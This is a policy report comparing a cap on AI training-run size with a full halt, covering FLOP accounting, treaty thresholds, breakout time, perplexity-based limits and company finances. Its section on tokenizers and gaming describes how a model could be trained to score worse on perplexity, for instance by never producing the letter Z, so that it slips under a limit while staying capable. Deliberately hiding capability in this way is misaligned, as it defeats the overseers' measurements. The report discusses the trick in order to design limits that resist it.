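# Capping the size of frontier AI training runs as an alternative to a full halt

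## What would be frozen, and what would go on?

A size cap on AI training forbids any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation and allows all smaller runs. The version considered here sets the limit at the largest run completed so far. The main alternative is a halt, which would stop all training that makes frontier models (the most capable of their day) more capable. Only some versions of a halt would let companies keep serving their existing models.

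Both ideas belong to a debate about deliberately slowing AI development, which the industry calls "pacing". Senior scientists at the leading companies joined the debate in late 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded with data from his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pachocki's limits would rest largely on how well a model predicts text, whereas a size cap depends only on how much computation went into the model.

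### From raw text to a product

A language model is a program with very many adjustable values, called parameters. During pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model receives some text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), an article from Info Data, the data blog of the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, attributes the huge amount of arithmetic in AI training to repeating this step over enormous quantities of data.

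The raw model that results can continue a text plausibly, but it has had little practice at being useful. Post-training provides that practice, mostly through reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the parameters are adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of all training computation, according to a joint article by writers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. Post-training's share has grown since then. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, lists reinforcement learning beside pre-training among the company's "big bets".

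Before a company commits to a long and expensive run, its researchers test methods on many smaller ones. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms first. These trials take a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) repeats the institute's estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

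Once training ends, the company runs the model for customers and its own staff. This is called inference, and it took roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Engineers also build products around a finished model by giving it tools, such as web search or database access. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers point out that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, is far better at coding than the model inside it. The gain came from design work that added no training computation.

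### Counting the operations

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication on a computer. The abbreviation sometimes means operations per second, but here it always means a total. Companies rarely publish the total for a run, so outsiders estimate it, and Info Data describes the two usual ways.

One way to estimate the computation used in a training run is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. The fraction, called utilisation, is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and each other.

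Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers; with the more precise 16-bit numbers, the speed is about half that, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴. Suppose a utilisation of 40% and a run of 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

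The other way is to calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. For a standard design, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. By the same formula, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 170 trillion tokens. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number of active parameters.

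The formula also shows why numerical precision does not change the count. The model and the data fix the number of operations, and using 8-bit numbers only lets the chips finish sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from the large developers' industry body, therefore counts every operation the same at any precision. It excludes operations that developers repeat only to save memory, and branches of a model that they try and then discard.

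Epoch AI's estimates of "training compute" similarly cover the final run, including pre-training and post-training, but exclude the experiments that led up to it and ancillary work, such as running one model to write training data for another. Epoch AI judges that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 was smaller than that for the earlier GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5's development as a whole, experiments included, probably took more computing. A cap on the size of a run would not limit experiments or ancillary work unless its drafters included them.

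### The largest runs so far

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train, according to a New York Times graphic of October 2026 cited by Info Data. That is more than 50 million times as many operations as GPT-1 took in 2018. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), calls Astra OpenAI's largest training project to date and cites the company's research vice president as saying that it was pre-trained on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. The two figures are consistent, since 100,000 chips running at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, a plausible rate for the Nvidia generation after the H100, would reach 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days at 40% utilisation.

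The previous record was about half as large. Epoch AI's summary of key figures, not yet updated for Astra, lists Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The summary also estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

The largest known training run has lately grown more slowly than that trend. It only doubled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and Astra, when the old rate would have produced a sixfold rise. GPT-5 may be part of the explanation. Epoch AI attributed its modest size to market pressure, because scaling up post-training further would have taken OpenAI more time, and predicted that the next flagship's run would probably be larger than GPT-4.5's, as Astra's was. Growth may soon slow for another reason. Longer runs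 have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027. After that, growth would have to come from more or faster chips.

If fivefold annual growth resumed from Astra's level, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2027 and 2.5 × 10²⁸ a year later. A cap at today's size would prevent those runs.

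Many recent models used far less compute than the cap would allow. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models have used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly comments there on the scale of training, replies that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. He also guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right, a cap at Astra's size would force Anthropic to shrink its next large run by a third.

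### Four regimes

The table compares a cap with a halt and with the two extremes. The ceiling in the third row is Astra's estimated size, but some treaty proposals would set a far lower ceiling.

| Regime | Pre-training | Post-training | Experiments | Serving customers | New products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips off | Stops | Stops | Stop | Stops | None, and existing ones go dark |
| Halt, with existing models still served | Stops for frontier models | Stops wherever it would make a frontier model more capable | Stop if they aim at more capable frontier models; safety research may continue | Continues | Only those that companies can build around existing models |
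| Size cap at today's level | Continues in runs of up to about 10²⁷ FLOP, with no limit on their number | Continues, within the ceiling if the rule counts it | Continue, each below the ceiling | Continues | Continue, with new models inside them |
| No limit | Continues, in larger and larger runs | Continues and grows | Continue and grow | Continues | Continue |

A halt and a cap differ most in the middle columns. Under a halt with serving allowed, customers keep using the models that were available when it began, and improvement comes only from better tools around them. Under a cap, developers keep releasing new models. A cap set at the size of the largest run to date would have blocked none of today's models, and developers could keep using every method that produced them.

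They could also do so more often, because a cap limits the size of each run but not how many runs a company may carry out. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs a month of the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, and expected a second site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, the Wisconsin site alone could complete four or five runs of Astra's size a month.

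Whoever enforces a halt has to decide which experiments and post-training would make a frontier model more capable, and much safety research uses the same chips and methods. A cap requires only a limit on the size of a training run, though its drafters would still have to decide what counts toward that limit. If further post-training counts toward the original run, a model already at the limit can receive no more of it, but if each round counts as a new run, the model can go on improving for years.

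### The open letter of 2023

The best-known call for a pause took the form of a cap. In March 2023, days after GPT-4 came out, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. Because of news coverage, people remember it as a demand for an AI pause, which is how the technology site The Decoder described it at the time.

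The letter's text is narrower. It states that its proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and it does not tell companies to stop serving GPT-4 or building products on that model. It asks developers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent, which requires experiments and post-training. It also quotes, with approval, OpenAI's remark that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computation they use for new models. The Future of Life Institute was asking for what the third row of the table describes, for at least six months, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

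Unlike a size cap, the letter limits how powerful a model may be, and it gives no figure in FLOP or method of measurement. In 2023 the distinction hardly mattered, because more powerful models were generally larger ones. It matters now because Anthropic's disclosure implies that most of its 2026 models took at most about five times the computation of GPT-4, yet they can do a great deal that GPT-4 could not. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed them, but the letter's wording would have ruled them out. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from September 2025, drops the comparison with an existing model and asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

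The value of a size cap depends on how much a full halt would cost and on whether limiting the size of runs would restrain dangerous capability at all. A halt would idle expensive chips and put revenue and contracts at risk, and those costs may push any serious attempt at a pause toward a cap, even if its supporters first wanted something else. The effect on capability is uncertain because much of a model's ability now comes from better methods and from work outside the largest run.

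## How large a training run would be allowed, and how would it be measured?

Published drafts of a treaty on AI training set the largest permitted run at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The upper limit is almost exactly the size of GPT-6 Astra's run, so it matches the cap described so far in this report. The lower limit would in effect be a halt, because nobody could train a new frontier model within it using today's methods.

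### The main proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, states would regulate developers, for example by requiring outside audits and risk assessments. GPT-4 was already at about twenty times the Moratorium Threshold, so signatories would have had to switch it off, which the Future of Life Institute's letter had not asked for. Miotti expected the Moratorium Threshold to fall over time, because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous systems with less computing. Under the draft treaty, governments would meet at least once a year to review it.

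A much longer draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using any model that existed when the agreement took effect, but nobody could give such a model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The draft limits retraining rather than use because a treaty can stop large-scale retraining but cannot stop people from running copies they have already downloaded. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been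 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and reports that four specify a threshold: the MIRI draft, a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues on a "pause button" for AI, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The table adds Miotti's older treaty.

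| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban compared with Astra's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 1/1,000 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² | 1/1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | None given | 1/100 |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About equal |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About equal |

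Miotti's figure thus rose a thousandfold in two years. But *A Narrow Path* also limits processing speed to 10¹⁹ operations per second, which makes it stricter than its ceiling alone would make it. Hardware at that limit would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI considers nine months about the longest worthwhile run, and in that time the hardware could complete at most 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of Astra's total. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow a run of Astra's size in about four months at full speed.

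### Why MIRI aims so low

MIRI's draft international AI agreement proposed capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would have cost around a million dollars. The cap was one five-hundredth the size of the largest known run when the draft was published, Grok 4's, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI explains the choice in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

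The main reason for a low ceiling is that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or a model that could do AI research without human help. Developers forecast the results of large runs with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs that relate computation to prediction error. These formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and they do not predict which abilities will appear at a given error. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. A ceiling that is too low would keep developers from building useful models, while one that is too high might allow an irreversible disaster.

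MIRI also thought that frontier models might already be close to dangerous. By 2025, AI companies were saying they could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that models were speeding up AI development inside the companies.

The rest of the margin allows for algorithmic progress. MIRI expected any agreement to take one to two years to come into force, and it used an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP under the agreement would be as effective as one of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI wrote. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. So the ceiling would have allowed new models about as capable as R1, or perhaps better.

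The margin would shrink as training became more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a run at MIRI's ceiling would match Astra after a little over six years. MIRI believes that recent progress has been much faster, and with a tenfold gain each year, a run at the ceiling would match Astra after three years. Its draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of runs. A cap at today's level has no such margin, because the first run of Astra's size to use better methods than Astra's would produce a better model.

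Treaties have set limits below existing levels before, and Scher and colleagues give two examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. MIRI's rule would be milder in that it would not require destroying any existing model.

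### The case for allowing runs of today's size

The argument for a higher ceiling is that developers have completed runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and more, very large numbers of people have used the resulting models, and no catastrophe has followed. On this view, a ceiling hundreds of times lower would forbid a great deal of useful work to prevent a harm that runs of this size have not caused. MIRI itself accepts that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", and it did not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the way it was worried about.

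A high ceiling is also easier to enforce, because larger runs are easier to detect. MIRI concedes that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, but it chose to give this difference little weight.

But the experience so far is with models built using the methods of their day. It supports the claim that a run is tolerable if its effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) is no greater than that of past runs, but it does not support a fixed cap on operations. If efficiency improved threefold a year, holding effective compute at Astra's level would require lowering the cap from 10²⁷ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁶ after one year and about 10²⁶ after two. Anyone who relies on the absence of catastrophe so far should therefore want a cap that starts at today's level and then falls, much as in Miotti's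 treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead assumes that governments would raise the limit in steps as they met agreed conditions. He adds that even a compute limit below the size of common runs would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would continue to improve.

The right level also depends on the aim. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and would in principle accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew where the danger began. Someone mainly worried about unemployment might want a cap low enough to prevent any improvement.

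### Setting the limit by breakout time

A limit on training runs can be unsafe even if every model trained within it is harmless, because a violator could still go on to build a dangerous model before anyone reacted. In arms control, the time a violator would need to do this is called the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from enough material for a bomb. By the same reasoning, an AI limit would depend on how long a well-equipped violator would need to train a dangerous model, and the current frontier would not matter in itself.

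On this view, the frontier is a poor guide to how large a run to allow, because AI models help to build their successors. A model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up work on the next model, whereas enriched uranium does nothing to speed up further enrichment. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may therefore take much less time than the fifth before it. A model four-fifths of the way there could be harmless in everyday use and still leave governments only a few months to detect and stop a violation.

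Chips matter to breakout time at least as much as the training limit. Suppose a run three times the size of Astra's would be dangerous with today's methods. At a plausible speed, it would take 100,000 recent chips almost a year and 300,000 chips four months, and a size cap would let a company legally own all 300,000. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan has this problem, since it also lets existing chips stay in use under monitoring. They write that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's limits do slow down small hidden groups of chips. The draft allows no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and those would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

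Finke recommends that signatories give four months' notice before they withdraw from the treaty, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. This would leave members just enough time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that had obtained the chips and begun to build.

A government that wanted at least a year to respond might aim for two or three, because any estimate of AI progress could be badly wrong. If AI could take over all AI research within one to two years at the present pace, today's best models already leave too small a margin. A cap at today's level would then come too late, and governments would have to delete the newest models or take chips away from developers. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the limit would have to drop again.

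Physicists can calculate how long a given set of centrifuges needs to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but there is no comparable way to calculate breakout time for AI. The ignorance that led MIRI to choose a low ceiling applies equally to the time a violator would need. Asking about breakout time is still better because it brings chips and existing models into the decision, but it does not produce a more reliable number.

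### Counting operations or scoring abilities

All of these proposals count operations (FLOP), mainly because a developer knows the total before a run starts. A regulator can therefore refuse permission before any dangerous model exists, and inspectors can check the declared figure against the chips. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

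The drafters still have to define an operation. Miotti's treaty counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the treaty would not count those runs. The MIRI draft instead uses the higher of two figures, the number of operations performed and the equivalent number at 16 bits. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation, and a developer cannot lower its count by going below 16 bits.

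A FLOP count doesn't measure efficiency, however it is defined. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained well below the record size, which shows how much developers can gain from better methods. backslashN calls this bad news for agreements that depend on checking computation, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to build dangerous models.

A capability score measures something much closer to the danger. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many tests on one scale, and it rises whether a model improves through size, algorithms or post-training. But testers can score a model only once it exists, so a developer might learn that it had crossed the line when the forbidden model was already on its computers, where someone could copy or steal it. Testers can also miss abilities that a better prompt or tool would bring out. Anthropic has said it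 prefers capability evaluations, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company did not name a concrete metric.

### What perplexity measures

The cap could be set on perplexity, a measure between FLOP and a capability score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, so it improves with better methods as well as with more computation. Developers can forecast it from small runs and check it during a large run, and could therefore stop before crossing the limit.

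The calculation starts with the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on for a text of T tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplied together these make 0.04, whose natural logarithm is −3.22. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.80, and e^0.80 is a perplexity of about 2.2. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

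*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model with lower (better) perplexity is not always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, two models might each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right with 99% confidence but gives the true answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.1%, so its log-perplexity is 0.70. The second gets eight right with 80% confidence and gives the true answer a probability of 40% on the two it misses, so its log-perplexity is only 0.36 even though it makes more mistakes.

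### Pachocki's common limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a common measure for the whole industry. Pachocki sees modern AI as mostly training a good predictor on a very large body of data and then harnessing the intelligence that results. He thinks new and unexpected abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity should show how close the next ones are, regardless of how much of the research AI has done itself.

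He published OpenAI's internal figures to support the idea. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes them as scores for predicting the next token in code that OpenAI kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't claim to know what they will be. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%, the model at 0.76 gave it 47%, and a model in Pachocki's range would give it about 50%.

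The proposal is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each limit would hold until developers reached a set milestone, and then a new limit with its own milestone would replace it. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Since a lower score is better, each limit would be a floor. He does not set the first limit at 0.70 or any other figure. The window is his forecast of where new abilities will appear, though it would be natural to read it as suggesting a limit just above it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while.

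If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a perplexity floor slightly below GPT-4's score, the far more capable GPT-5.2 would have complied. Mowshowitz points out that the two models, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models with published parameters improve at about half the usual rate when perplexity stays the same. But the perplexity of OpenAI's models fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onward, so a limit would restrain much more now than it would have then. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the measurements exaggerate the drop, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the drop is an artefact.

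### Tokenizers, gaming and the replies

A model's score per token depends on how its text is split into tokens, and companies do this differently. Davidmanheim (2026) raised the problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day of Pachocki's post. Anthropic's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

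Suppose two models predict a 500-character passage equally well, with negative log probabilities adding up to 100 for each. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 125 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other's splits it into 160, its log-perplexity is 0.625, which is already past Pachocki's window. Dividing by characters instead gives both models a score of 0.20. Three OpenAI employees responded to Davidmanheim's objection by saying that the company had not made a specific proposal and that such an adjustment was easy. They are right about the arithmetic. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that a company acting in good faith to seek a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

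A harder problem is that developers under a limit would benefit from a bad score. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

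Weaker versions would also work. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a million. Each adds 13.8 to the sum, which raises the average by about 0.13. A model that would otherwise score 0.69 would score 0.82 and appear well short of the window.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect auditors to catch such crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by giving the model a little extra training to see whether its score suddenly improves. Other cases would be harder to judge. A company might have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either change could make its score impossible to compare with other models' scores. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. A FLOP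 limit is better in this respect, because a developer cannot make a run look smaller by making the model slightly worse.

The critics disagree about what to do in the meantime. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers agreed on rules. Larsen and colleagues would accept even a simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki names no one for that role. Larsen and colleagues expect such a limit to delay dangerous models somewhat, and they think companies could correct its faults later, including the build-up of unused algorithms while it is in force. Anthropic has since released its own perplexity figures, so two leading developers have now published the measure a common limit would need.

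## How much of the cost of a halt would a cap avoid?

A company that had to switch off all its AI chips would lose all its income but still have to pay most of its bills. A size cap would avoid that loss of income, but so would a halt that let companies keep serving their existing models, because customers pay to use finished models. A cap would save more than such a halt only later, and only if models trained under the cap sold better than the old ones.

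### What the companies earn and owe

A developer that stopped training would still owe rent on chips and buildings, payments under power contracts, interest on its debts, and salaries. It could cut some of these costs over a few years, but very few within months.

Anthropic published its financial figures in October 2026, in a prospectus filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes the third-quarter figures from an amended filing. Revenue was $17.0 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity.

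OpenAI has not yet filed a prospectus, so its results come from documents for investors. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI had revenue of $10.0 billion in the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
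|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | −$10.9 billion (−$13.5 billion with pay in shares) |
| Operating costs these figures imply | $17.5 billion | $20.9 billion ($23.5 billion with pay in shares) |
| Known compute commitments | $895 billion in total | About $50 billion for 2026 alone |

The two revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The figures in the last row also cover different periods. Rijo's figure for Anthropic covers all future years, while Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI covers one year, in which the company planned to spend about three times as much on computing as in 2025.

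The third row shows roughly what each company would lose in a quarter with all its chips off. The actual loss would be a little lower, because the company would save on electricity and would no longer owe cloud partners a share of sales. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, which would cover about seven quarters of a halt at the third quarter's rate of spending.

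Anthropic's creditors might demand repayment sooner. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and endanger its access to computing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Some of its contracts also require minimum payments regardless of demand. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion.

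Anthropic's customers have promised much less to Anthropic than it has promised to its compute suppliers. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts commitments of up to $750 billion in the original filing with about $10.8 billion of services that customers had contracted for by June but not yet received. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895 billion of commitments in the amended filing, so they make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

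Mills reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, which makes any limit on training a business risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will accept other forms of pacing only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, a limit on Anthropic alone would threaten the company's survival, while a limit on everyone would mainly threaten its growth.

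A company's loss is also different from the loss to society as a whole. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft would be no worse off if OpenAI kept paying for idle chips, but would bear the loss itself if OpenAI stopped. In a shutdown, society would lose the work people could no longer do with the models, and whatever better models would have added.

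### A hundred units of compute

A simplified company makes the four regimes easier to compare. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a developer might divide its computing: 19% for serving customers, 4% for safeguards that check for misuse, 64% for research and development that makes models more capable, 4% for other research and 7% idle. The remaining 2% appears to be customer use that also supplies training data, and the calculation below assigns it no income.

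Suppose the company has 100 units of compute and uses 19 of them for serving. Each unit costs 1 a year, whether or not it is used, and each serving unit earns 4.

| Regime | Income | Cost | First-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips off | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Halt, with existing models still served | 76 | 100 | −24 |
| Size cap at today's level | 76 | 100 | −24 |
| No limit | 76 | 100 | −24 |

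Compared with a complete shutdown, a cap saves 76, the company's entire income. A halt that allows serving saves the same amount, so in the first year a cap has no financial advantage over it. Anyone who defends a cap by saying that a halt would destroy the industry's revenue is comparing the cap with a shutdown, which few supporters of a halt demand.

The result does not depend much on the numbers chosen. OpenAI spent roughly $17 billion on computing in 2025, assuming its 2026 budget is three times that amount, and earned $13.07 billion. It therefore earned about $78 for every $100 it spent on computing, almost the same as in the example, although it used about half its computing for serving and earned much less per unit of that computing.

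Anthropic did better than the imaginary company. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Serving took about a fifth of the total, close to Larsen and Dean's 19%, but revenue was $16.28 billion, almost $7 for each dollar spent on serving. Tully puts the adjusted operating profit for those six months at $1.62 billion. That profit is what remained after paying for the research chips, so Anthropic could have left them idle for the whole period and still made the same amount.

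Over a longer period, a halt might save a company money. Developers spend heavily on research partly because their rivals do, and a halt that bound all of them would remove that reason. Anthropic could cancel the parts of its contracts that allow it and stop ordering chips for research. Under a cap, companies would keep competing below the ceiling, and none could safely cut its research budget first.

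### What new models are worth

A cap mainly preserves the sale of new models. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI, which both temporarily paused training that year, as wary of slowing so much that customers would switch to a more capable rival. Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's third quarter suggests the worry is justified. Revenue growth slowed after a period in which, he writes, users disliked several of the company's models and rivals had improved.

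But a halt that applied to every developer would also stop rivals from pulling ahead, so companies at the frontier would keep their relative positions. They would still be threatened by weaker developers if the rules let those developers train until they caught up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models anyone could run on a personal computer trailed the frontier by less than a year, and inferred that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. Within a year or so of such a halt, customers might be able to get models similar to today's best very cheaply.

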